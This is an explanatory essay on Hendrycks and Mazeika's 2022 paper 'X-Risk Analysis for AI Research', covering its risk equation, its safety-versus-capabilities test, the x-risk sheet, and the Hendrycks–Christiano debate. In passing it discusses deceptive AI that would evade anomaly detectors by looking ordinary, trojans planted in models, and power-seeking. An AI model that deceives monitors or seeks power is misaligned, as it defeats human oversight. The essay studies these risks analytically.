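# "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" and the balance between safety and capabilities

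## The 2022 paper and the ideas it builds on

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, is a guide to judging whether a piece of machine learning research makes a catastrophe from artificial intelligence less likely. Hendrycks was then in the last year of a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mazeika was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They posted the paper on 13 June 2022 and last revised it on 20 September. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent global tyranny would also qualify.

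The paper has three parts. The first takes concepts from safety engineering, which is used to keep chemical plants and aircraft safe, and applies them to AI. The second considers how today's research can affect future systems. The third covers the balance between a system's safety and its general capabilities, meaning broadly useful abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and planning. The authors want safety research to improve safety more than it improves these capabilities. Appendices add eight speculative hazards, twelve research problems and the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their own work.

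Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for mainstream machine learning researchers, many of whom had little patience in 2022 for talk of existential risk, so they make a modest case for taking the subject seriously. They cite estimates that put the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next century in the single-digit percentages. They argue that a rare event with enormous consequences still deserves preparation, and give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

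### Origins

Hendrycks had addressed the same readers more guardedly the previous September in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The paper leaves existential risk almost entirely implicit. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, that phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would have alienated academics, and that he wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on safety.

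In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside dropped the reticence in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of five online posts that the June paper supplements. Their approach has three "pillars". The first is that safety researchers should adopt the habits that have made machine learning productive, such as breaking a distant goal into small problems with measurable results. The second is that they should attend to the organisations and incentives around an AI system as well as the system itself. The third is that they should minimise capabilities externalities, which are gains in general capabilities that come as a side effect of work meant to improve safety.

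This last demand makes most sense given the ambition to recruit. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted thousands of researchers, and they judged that safety work which also advances capabilities does not scale safely to a community of that size, even if a dozen specialists might be trusted to weigh safety gains against capability gains case by case. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and Mazeika have since published much of their work, still lists the rule among its guiding principles on its research page, *CAIS AI Safety Research*.

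The idea behind the rule goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will probably fail, and that people have more influence over how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and sensors before biological weapons.

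Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's essay when they write of improving safety "differentially", but they compare two properties of the same technology, which are harder to separate than the different technologies Bostrom compared. The principle also doesn't settle which technologies are dangerous. In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, arguing that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway and that it would help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. A reader who shares that view can fully accept differential development and still want AI to advance faster.

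### Tools from safety engineering

In the vocabulary that Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt, a *hazard* is a source of danger with the potential to harm. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, property or other things come into contact with the hazard, and *vulnerability* is their susceptibility to its effects. The three combine in an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and prevalent the danger is. For example, the owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard from a leak by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from any town, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" calls the equation "notional" and adds that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". An extended version divides the product by the ability to cope, which means the ability to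 recover after an accident.

For reliability they use a scale from the mathematician Terence Tao. A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines of reliability, where

k = −log10(1 − p)

If p is 90%, the probability of failure is 0.1, whose base-10 logarithm is −1, so k = 1. If p is 99.99%, the probability of failure is 0.0001 and k = 4. Reductions in failure are easier to see on this scale than in percentages. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine out of ten failures and raises k from 3 to 4, though the percentage barely changes.

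Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that protection against existential risk never becomes reliable enough, as most products do, because a single failure is permanent. They assume that catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). The average wait is then one divided by the rate, so cutting the rate tenfold makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. At a 10% chance of catastrophe per century, the average wait is about 950 years; at 1%, it is about 9,950. Moving from 90% to 99% reliability, which adds a second nine, therefore adds some 9,000 years, and a third nine would add some 90,000. For this reason, they see no steeply diminishing returns. They admit that the assumption is simplistic. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to achieve each further nine.

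An analyst using either of these tools treats a risk as something that can be isolated and reduced. Much of the rest of the paper's first part runs counter to this approach. Following Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT and a leading figure in safety engineering, "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" rejects the search for a "root cause". Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure back along a chain of events to the one that set it off. Complex systems have feedback loops and many causes acting at once, so the chain leaves out much of what mattered. For example, not every smoker gets lung cancer and not every patient with lung cancer smoked, so an analyst who accepted only unbroken chains would have to conclude that smoking doesn't cause the disease.

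"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" favors asking how various factors contributed to a failure. These factors include safety culture (the attitudes of the people who build the system), the safety team's staff and computing power, pressure to deliver quickly, and operators who ignore warnings after too many false alarms. A research project can therefore reduce existential risk without fixing any particular failure, for instance by making a safety feature cheaper.

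Other writers have also applied Leveson's ideas to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter in her honour that appeared a few months before "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", argues that no technical choice about the model or algorithm can make an AI system safe on its own. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method of hazard analysis to the most advanced models. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's best-known book, is by someone who used one of the book's diagrams as a starting point when modelling loss of control over AI at the British government's AI Security Institute.

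Once indirect contributions count, however, researchers can claim that almost any project makes one. The demand for a direct causal story was too strict, but it did exclude some projects, so the paper needs another test to replace it.

### Four research areas and a running example

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into the same four areas as the 2021 paper and match each to a part of the risk equation.

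| Research area | Purpose | Term it lowers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstanding attackers and unusual situations | Vulnerability | Inputs designed to fool a model |
| Monitoring | Identifying hazards, including misuse and hidden functions | Exposure | Anomaly detection |
| Alignment | Making the model itself less hazardous | Hazard | Honesty; aversion to power |
| Systemic safety | Reducing risks in the system's wider setting | All three | Machine learning for cyberdefence |

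In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth of the 2022 posts, Hendrycks and Woodside separate alignment from robustness by the source of the danger. Alignment deals with models that pursue the wrong goals, and robustness deals with vulnerability to hazards from any other source. Monitoring fits its term least well, because a detector only warns the operators, who may not act in time, rather than removing anyone from danger.

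Researchers track progress in such areas with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes the results of different models comparable. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a benchmark for image recognition, and a model's score is the share of photographs it labels correctly. A safety benchmark is meant to measure how safe a model is. One example from the Center for AI Safety is WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Hendrycks and Mazeika value benchmarks because they turn a vague goal into a problem that many groups can work on at once. In a 2024 study, however, the two men and their co-authors questioned whether many safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability.

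Anomaly detection is the paper's running example. A model trained to sort photographs into a fixed set of categories will put any photograph into one of them, even if the object in it belongs to none. An anomaly detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, so that the system can pass the strangest inputs to a person or fall back on a cautious default. The simplest detectors use the model's confidence, treating an input as more suspect when the model gives its best guess a lower probability. The usual performance measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen ordinary input. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

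The authors hope this technique will be useful well beyond photographs. They imagine a "watchdog" that detects rogue AI systems well in advance, and detectors that continually scan hospitals for new biological hazards. Hendrycks had already written in the Alignment Newsletter that anomaly detection was "indispensable" for reducing existential risks, including deceptive AI. But the paper contains no experiment testing whether results on ImageNet carry over to deceptive systems, which, unlike odd photographs, would have every reason to look ordinary.

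### Influencing systems that do not yet exist

Nobody in 2022 could experiment on the powerful future systems that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika, so the second part of their paper is about shaping the process that will lead to those systems. One recommendation is to build safety in early. The designers of many early Internet protocols did not plan for security, and users still face security problems as a result. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite an estimate, from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense on aircraft acquisition, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. That figure may not apply to machine learning, because developers can retrain and patch a model after release far more easily than an aircraft maker can redesign a wing.

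A second approach is to improve the tradeoffs that affect safety. Future developers will decide which safety features to include by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, such as lost performance. Researchers can reduce that loss now. They can also remove vulnerabilities, which makes attacks harder and therefore rarer and weaker. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" treats this approach as more realistic than looking for a perfect solution, since no one can eliminate the risk entirely.

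"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" also considers the possibility of a crisis. It quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who held that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". If anomaly detectors are simple and reliable by the time one occurs, regulators could require them.

The paper uses three criteria for choosing among problems: importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness and tractability. On a rough scale of one to three dots, anomaly detection gets three for importance and two for each of the others, while honest AI gets three for importance and neglectedness and two for tractability. The paper counts a problem as more tractable if researchers are already making progress on a benchmark for it, which gives benchmark makers considerable influence over what the field works on.

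### How much weight the risk equation can bear

The terms of the equation can be measured for a chemical plant. Suppose a plant leaks once every ten years, 200 people live or work within reach of a leak, and each leak injures 5% of them. The expected harm is 0.1 × 200 × 0.05, or one injury a year. Moving the plant so that only 20 people are within reach cuts this to one injury a decade. Nobody has comparable units for AI, and it is unclear how to put a number on the severity of a tendency to seek power or on humanity's exposure to it.

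The product can mislead even when its terms are given numbers. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised a similar formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. One problem is that the terms may be correlated. Suppose that system A has a hazard of 0.9 and an exposure of 0.1 on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half, while system B has 0.4 for both every day, with vulnerability equal throughout. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, so A looks riskier. But A's actual product is 0.09 every day, so B is riskier. With AI the correlation is probably positive, since the most capable models tend to be both the most hazardous and the most widely used. Multiplying averages would then understate the risk.

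Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid most of this because they don't calculate anything. The equation has respectable support as a way of breaking a risk into parts. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed the related formula as a "philosophically suitable framework" for this, but wrote it as an unspecified function rather than a product.

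In one place, though, "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" draws a stronger conclusion from the equation. It argues that if people lose control of a powerful AI, their ability to cope may be zero, and that since existential risks are permanent by definition, the equation "shows" that the risk is "limitlessly great". An equation whose symbols merely indicate interaction cannot show that. Taken literally, the result would also be useless for setting priorities, because half of an infinite risk is still infinite. It is also hard to reconcile with the nines of reliability, where each tenfold reduction is supposed to count.

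Better data may not make the numbers reliable either. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that systems drift toward higher risk over time and that the past is a poor predictor of the future. She adds that probabilistic risk analysis has done poorly in the few scientific evaluations of it. If she is right about the drift, the constant rate in the Poisson calculation is also wrong.

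Because its terms have no units, the equation serves only as a checklist. A researcher can use it to see where a project might help, but not whether it helps on balance. For example, a training method might make a model less vulnerable to attack but also more capable, and therefore potentially more hazardous and more widely used. That would lower some terms and raise others, with no way to add up the result. For such cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika use measurement instead, with one score for safety and another for general capabilities.

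## The authors' case: improve safety without advancing capabilities

Separate scores for safety and general capabilities make sense only if one can change without the other. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this is possible, because intelligence and good character are distinct in people. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished intellectual virtues from moral ones, and someone knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous may still be dishonest or cruel. Similarly, making an AI system more intelligent has a mixed effect on safety. The system could avoid more mistakes and help people make wiser decisions, but it could also do more damage, either because someone directed it to or because people had lost control of it.

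To measure progress on a safety goal, researchers usually choose a metric, such as the AUROC of an anomaly detector, and look for methods that raise it. But a method may raise the metric only because it makes the model more capable in general. Since the added capability could reduce or increase risk, the higher score doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the point with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric and has the same general capabilities, while Model C scores higher on both. A researcher who reports only the safety metric can present B and C as the same kind of success, although C has a capabilities externality whose effect on risk is unknown.

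So far the argument shows that C's effect on risk is less clear than B's, but not that C is more dangerous than B, or even than A. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that capabilities are neither inherently good nor bad and that humanity will eventually need them. To conclude that safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities, they need the further premise that plenty of other people will advance them anyway.

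### Where safety and capabilities overlap

Some techniques that made models more capable also made them safer by the usual metrics. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns its task, improves accuracy, and in 2019 Hendrycks and Mazeika found with a colleague that it also improves robustness. They found much the same for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting one part of it from another. The other two examples in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" are conjectures. A system with a better model of the world might cause fewer unintended consequences, and one that plans further ahead might avoid irreversible actions.

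Work on safety goals can also improve capabilities. Some researchers regard learning what users prefer as a safety goal. But companies have long used human feedback to improve search engines, advertising and machine translation, and by 2022 developers were using it to train language models to summarise, answer questions and write code. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences tends to make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest instead teaching models lasting human values, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure.

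In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Woodside add that preferences about tasks may matter little in a world that AI has greatly changed. They also warn that teaching models ethics can advance general capabilities. To apply a moral theory that judges actions by their consequences, a model must predict those consequences, so a researcher might be tempted to build a better general predictor. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend using the predictive ability that models already have.

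Truthfulness is a harder case because it combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is having true beliefs. Calibration is having the right degree of confidence in them, so that a model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Honesty is reporting beliefs faithfully. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is honest but inaccurate if its internal representations also point to Sydney, and dishonest if they point to Canberra. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy as a general capability and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

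A poorly chosen metric can mix up safety and capabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of probabilistic forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Two perfectly calibrated models can get different scores on yes-or-no questions. A model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time scores 0.25. One that always states 90% confidence and is right nine times out of ten scores 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81). The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. For this reason, Hendrycks and Woodside tell safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration.

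Honesty research isn't perfectly separable from capabilities research either. The same post concedes that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which someone could use to make the model more capable.

### The two-step test

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to support claims of differential safety progress with measurements. Researchers would first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, such as AUROC or accuracy on inputs designed to fool the model. They would then measure its effect on a proxy for general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games.

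The paper applies the test to anomaly detection by plotting the accuracy of many ImageNet models against their anomaly detection performance. More accurate models generally detect anomalies better, so the points follow a rising line. The line shows how much this safety metric improves by default with ordinary progress. One method in the plot only moves a model along the line, so it does not count as differential progress. Another does, because it lifts the model above the line with little change in accuracy.

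The calculation is simple. If ordinary models gain b points of AUROC for each point of accuracy, then:

Differential gain = change in AUROC − b × change in accuracy

Suppose b is 0.5. The table gives three imaginary methods.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| Pure safety method | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| Mixed method | +4 | +5 | 3 |

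The paper contains two standards for research. The basic one is that research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and the mixed method meets it. The stricter one, for "more precautious" researchers, is that research should have minimal capabilities externalities, and only the pure safety method meets it.

Improving the balance between safety and capabilities, as the basic standard requires, doesn't guarantee the reduction in total risk that Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to demonstrate. If gaining four points of accuracy adds more risk than gaining five points of AUROC removes, the mixed method makes the world less safe. Researchers can't tell whether it does, because nobody knows how much a point of either score changes the risk. The stricter standard mostly avoids this problem by holding capabilities fixed, which may be the best argument for it.

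The authors also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would depend on where each scale starts. If a safety score rises from 60 to 70 while a capabilities score rises from 50 to 60, the ratio falls from 1.20 to 1.17. Adding 100 to every capabilities score changes nothing about the models, but the ratio then rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Distance from the trend line doesn't depend on where the scales start.

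Extending the line for anomaly detection to perfect accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%, so better image recognition alone would probably leave the detectors well short of perfect. That supports the case for dedicated safety work. But the plot covers only one task and one measure of capability. A method that leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged could still make a model cheaper to run, or give other researchers an idea for making models more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) later turned the second step into a recommendation that benchmark designers report how closely a new safety evaluation correlates with capabilities.

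### Three objections

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider three objections. Some researchers argue that they must advance capabilities, such as reasoning, to study certain long-term safety problems. The authors reply that many important and neglected problems don't require this. They add that capabilities research already gets plenty of attention, so safety researchers can wait for others to build more capable models and then study those. This reply supplies the premise missing from the argument about models A, B and C. It is persuasive for a researcher who is free to choose among problems, but less so if the most important problems appear only in models that nobody has built yet, since waiting then leaves less time to solve them. Hendrycks doesn't treat the rule as absolute. He would see more reason to accept capability gains if safety work became impossible without them.

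A second objection comes from research teams that think they should build powerful AI before anyone else because they trust their own motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika find it "highly dubious" that a team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They add that even if one could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

Finally, safety work might create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. The authors answer that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts in 2022, such as Google Brain, which had no safety research team. They add that the field should guard against the danger in future. This is their weakest reply, because it depends on conditions at the time. It also doesn't address safety measures that work. A model that really is more reliable is more attractive to deploy, even if its scores on capabilities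 tests don't change.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among those who dispute the rule itself.

### Judging whole areas of research

The two-step test applies to a finished method, but researchers have to choose a problem before they have a method. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Woodside therefore assess each area by how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities. An area looks most promising when both effects are very small.

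Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to resist inputs designed to fool it, is a good target for safety research because general progress barely improves it and work on it usually does little to advance capabilities. When the paper was written, no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple collection of handwritten digits. Nearly all robustness methods for image models fail to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and the leading one reduces it dramatically. But training language models on misleading examples written by hand seems to make them more capable, so the effect on capabilities depends on the technique as well as the research area.

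Power aversion means training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. General progress would probably make the problem worse, because seeking power becomes a better strategy as systems become more capable. Success would tend to reduce capabilities by restricting a model's options, so researchers can easily avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect. But the same restriction makes it hard to persuade people to use the technique, and Hendrycks and Woodside list the objection that no military would want it without international coordination.

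The most doubtful case is using machine learning to improve political leaders' decisions, for example by forecasting wars and other crises. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this area "tentative" and say it would be less fruitful if its externalities proved hard to avoid. They have good reason to worry, since their list of general capabilities includes prediction and planning.

Most of these verdicts rest on judgement rather than measurement, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had published in several of the areas they assessed.

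### The x-risk sheet

Researchers who fill in the x-risk sheet make the same kind of judgement about their own papers. Seven of the sheet's 15 items require written answers, and the other eight are checkboxes.

Items 1 to 8 cover the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Researchers first describe how the work should reduce existential risk, which hazards or vulnerabilities it affects directly, and which wider factors, such as safety culture, it affects indirectly. They then describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial. The last four items are tick boxes that list reasons the work might fail.

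Items 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. In item 9, researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves capabilities. In item 10, they argue against themselves by describing a way it could speed up general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. Items 11 to 14 are boxes for marking signs of externalities. Item 15 is for clarifications and doubts.

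The table lists the tick boxes, together with the answers that Hendrycks and Mazeika gave for a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training.

| Item | Meaning of a tick | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | The findings rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend heavily on particular settings | Blank |
| 6. Problem difficulty | No practical system is ever likely to do much better than people at the task | Ticked |
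| 7. Human unreliability | The approach depends strongly on hand-made features, expert supervision or human reliability | Blank |
| 8. Competitive pressures | The approach has a high cost in capabilities or economic value | Ticked |
| 11. General tasks | The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already pursue | Blank |
| 12. General goals | The work helps research on broad abilities such as reasoning, planning or efficiency | Blank |
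| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Blank |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | The safety gain comes with, or results from, other advances in AI | Blank |

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for small changes to an image that mislead the network, and the network then trains on the altered image. The connection to existential risk is indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that a powerful AI system pursuing a flawed objective would act like an attacker with full knowledge of that objective, finding and exploiting every flaw, so methods that make image classifiers hard to fool might one day help protect objectives from exploitation. They admit that the 2018 paper's measure of small image changes may not be relevant to objectives.

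Hendrycks and Mazeika don't explain the tick at item 6 on the completed sheet. They probably ticked it because the tiny changes that fool a network rarely fool people, which leaves networks little room to outperform people. They do explain item 8. Adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary images, slower to train and harder to implement, so most real-world image classifiers don't use it. In item 9 they count the same loss of accuracy in the method's favour, because it shows that the method makes models more robust without making them more capable. The two answers are consistent, but they show that a method can improve the balance and still do little for safety because few people will adopt it.

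The authors' answer to item 12 is less convincing. In item 10 they acknowledge that other research on adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models, but they leave item 12 blank, arguing that this was a one-off gain with limited potential and not part of the 2018 paper. Yet the item covers work that "facilitates" research on general capabilities as well as work that improves them directly. They are similarly lenient in the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, their own set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. To speed up their experiments, they made a popular software library generate text more efficiently. They admit that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but judge the effect too small for a tick.

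Researchers can apply the sheet leniently because they fill it in themselves and it has no score or pass mark. The instructions state that no individual answer decisively shows whether a project is relevant to existential risk. This leaves room for nuance, but it also means no combination of answers would disqualify a project.

### Who has used the sheet

At least seven papers published between June 2022 and February 2024 answer the sheet's questions, including three from the authors' own circle. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) is an early example, from an area that Hendrycks and Mazeika had called tentative. *Representation Engineering* (2023) steers a model by adjusting its internal activity. The researchers argue that this leaves the underlying model fixed and so doesn't make it broadly more capable. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language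 models and defences against them, is the latest known example. In its sheet, the researchers concede that automated attack tools could make AI systems more reliable and so strengthen the economic incentive to let them act autonomously, an effect that the two-step test would miss.

The other four papers appear to come from outside that circle. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on how models learn from human feedback when people differ in expertise, is the most candid. Its sheet acknowledges that better models of human judgements may further improve capabilities and hasten existential risk. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a new way of training language models on human preferences, which its sheet describes as a better way of aligning models. Hendrycks and Mazeika had singled out this kind of work for its externalities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) claims only to help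 detect unsafe systems and does not endorse any way of building safe ones. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) has no technical method to test, and its answers on capabilities are general remarks about technology and society.

The organisers of the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022, held at one of the main machine learning conferences, offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. Neither their announcement nor the ML Safety Newsletter mentions the sheet, so the prizes are not evidence that the workshop adopted it.

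In an early online discussion, a critic objected that researchers could find some remote scenario in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, and gave the forecasting paper as an example. Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks and posted as ThomasW, agreed that people would exploit safety questionnaires, but he thought they would exploit vague claims and personal influence more. Without a questionnaire, researchers could still tell funders that a paper was relevant to safety, and no one would have a written argument to challenge.

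Woodside preferred to limit the sheet to papers that claimed to be about AI safety or whose authors wanted safety funding, rather than have every conference require it. He hoped reviewers would challenge incorrect answers. His defence is reasonable up to a point, since the admissions in *The Expertise Problem* and *HarmBench* are more specific than most researchers would volunteer. But it depends on someone checking the answers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't assign anyone to do this.

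## The critics' case: avoiding capabilities is the wrong rule

A short introduction to the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum, one of the main discussion sites for alignment researchers. Its writer wanted research to evaluate tradeoffs between safety and capabilities rigorously, and saw the paper as a step towards making existential risk a normal subject in mainstream machine learning. The writer treated differential progress as an obvious goal, but in early 2023 Hendrycks and Paul Christiano argued at length over whether researchers should pursue it by avoiding capability gains.

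They did so in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, posted that January on the forum LessWrong. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had objected to people who treat capabilities and alignment as unrelated, saying "they're almost the same thing". He said progress on each had helped the other, and that deep learning would solve the remaining problems.

Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. He rejected Altman's broader claim and argued that what matters is how safe AI systems are at a given level of capability. If very capable systems will understand that they shouldn't kill people, he reasoned, reaching them sooner brings no benefit, because the weaker systems weren't going to kill anyone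 either.

But he agreed with Altman that a lot of safety work also makes AI more useful, and he thought avoiding such work would be a mistake. Researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for slightly slower adoption of AI, and he thought the loss would far outweigh the gain.

### What counts as a capability

Hendrycks answered that plenty of safety research does not affect general capabilities. His examples were most work on adversarial robustness, and research on transparency, anomaly detection, honesty and trojans, which are hidden functions planted in a model.

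Christiano disputed several of these examples. He argued that companies hold back many applications because machine learning is unreliable, so robustness research that works in practice will make products more valuable. He thought honesty was an even clearer case, since confident false statements were a major obstacle to deployment at companies such as Google. He expected much safety progress to come from solving problems that people already have, and such solutions nearly always have commercial value.

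Hendrycks replied that he doesn't equate general capabilities with commercial value. He meant broad abilities, and listed ones much like those on the x-risk sheet. For image models, the main measure is ImageNet accuracy, because it predicts performance on many other tasks. If robustness research became the best way to raise accuracy, he wrote, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should move on. He also defended honesty as a goal but gave up truthfulness, which includes accuracy.

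They also disagreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Christiano thought its externalities were often far from zero, especially for work that gives real insight into what models are doing. Hendrycks couldn't name a leading model whose gains in accuracy had come from interpretability research. Another participant suggested this might change, citing a December 2022 paper on a new model architecture.

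Hendrycks conceded that because safety is commercially valuable, even a pure safety improvement could bring dangerous systems sooner. He considered this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. He also objected that the same reasoning would count against any public discussion of existential risk, which draws attention, and perhaps investment, to AI. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) treats the worry as a problem in its own right, because alignment work might push a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for someone to deploy but not safe enough to prevent serious harm.

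Hendrycks's definition is easier to measure than Christiano's, and it leaves safety researchers with something to work on. Christiano considered "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term" far too vague a target for a strict rule, and Hendrycks could agree, because he wasn't defending that version. But his narrower definition excludes the commercial route to faster AI, which his own main example of harm depends on.

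### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI's alignment team made InstructGPT by training the language model GPT-3 with human feedback to follow instructions. Hendrycks argued that InstructGPT was instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. ChatGPT then made Google much more competitive and drew many billions of dollars into the field. InstructGPT counts as capabilities work by his definition, because his list of capabilities includes "executing clear instructions". But most of the acceleration he described came from investors and competitors reacting to a popular product.

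Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, letting anyone use it at the company's expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before that and used it for research with almost no publicity, although the company believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He argued that critics should object to companies deliberately generating hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable.

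Altman's interview gives this some support. He said outside developers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI kept encouraging them to build a chat product. So the model alone did not set off the boom. But OpenAI could not have set it off with a model that nobody wanted to talk to, and RLHF may have made people want to talk to this one.

Christiano later argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good dialogues. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, disputes this in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This result counts against Christiano's claim only if the larger model had also been trained on good examples. Ngo assumes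 it had, but the announcement he quotes identifies it only as GPT-3.

Ngo's other evidence is more direct. DeepMind used RLHF to train a chatbot called Sparrow, and its CEO, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo also reports that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, a project whose leader had justified it partly as alignment work, arguing that models that can look things up will be more honest.

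This history supports Hendrycks's claim that alignment research contributed to ChatGPT. But it doesn't show how much later a similar product would have appeared without that research, and the size of the externality depends on that delay.

### How much safety research speeds up AI

Christiano tried to estimate the effect for the field as a whole. He imagined that 10% of AI researchers work on safety and none of them worries about capabilities externalities. He guessed that if another 10% joined capabilities research, overall progress would speed up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so he put their effect at under 1%.

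He called this a rough argument that facts about particular cases could overturn. One weakness is that it starts from typical researchers. If one project in a thousand has an enormous effect, as ChatGPT might, that project may account for most of the total, and an argument based on the other 999 would leave it out.

A participant in the thread similarly argued that people concerned about safety have produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, including Christiano's own early work on human feedback. Christiano replied that AI researchers have always had plenty of clever ideas but have consistently undervalued spending more on larger models. He thought safety-minded people had accelerated AI almost entirely by correcting that mistake, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They did that deliberately, not as a side effect of safety research.

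The argument continued in February 2023 in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared early progress to an exponential curve and claimed that even a small push upwards has large consequences later. Commenters pointed out that this doesn't follow. If capability doubles every year, a one-off improvement of 1% brings each later milestone forward by log2(1.01) years, or about five days, even though the gap in capability keeps growing.

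Conjecture also warned that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher reasons that someone else would soon have done the same work. That is true, but Christiano's 1% already covered all safety researchers. A better objection is that the rate of growth isn't fixed. A sudden advance can attract money and talent that speed up later progress, and neither the curve nor the 1% estimate captures this well.

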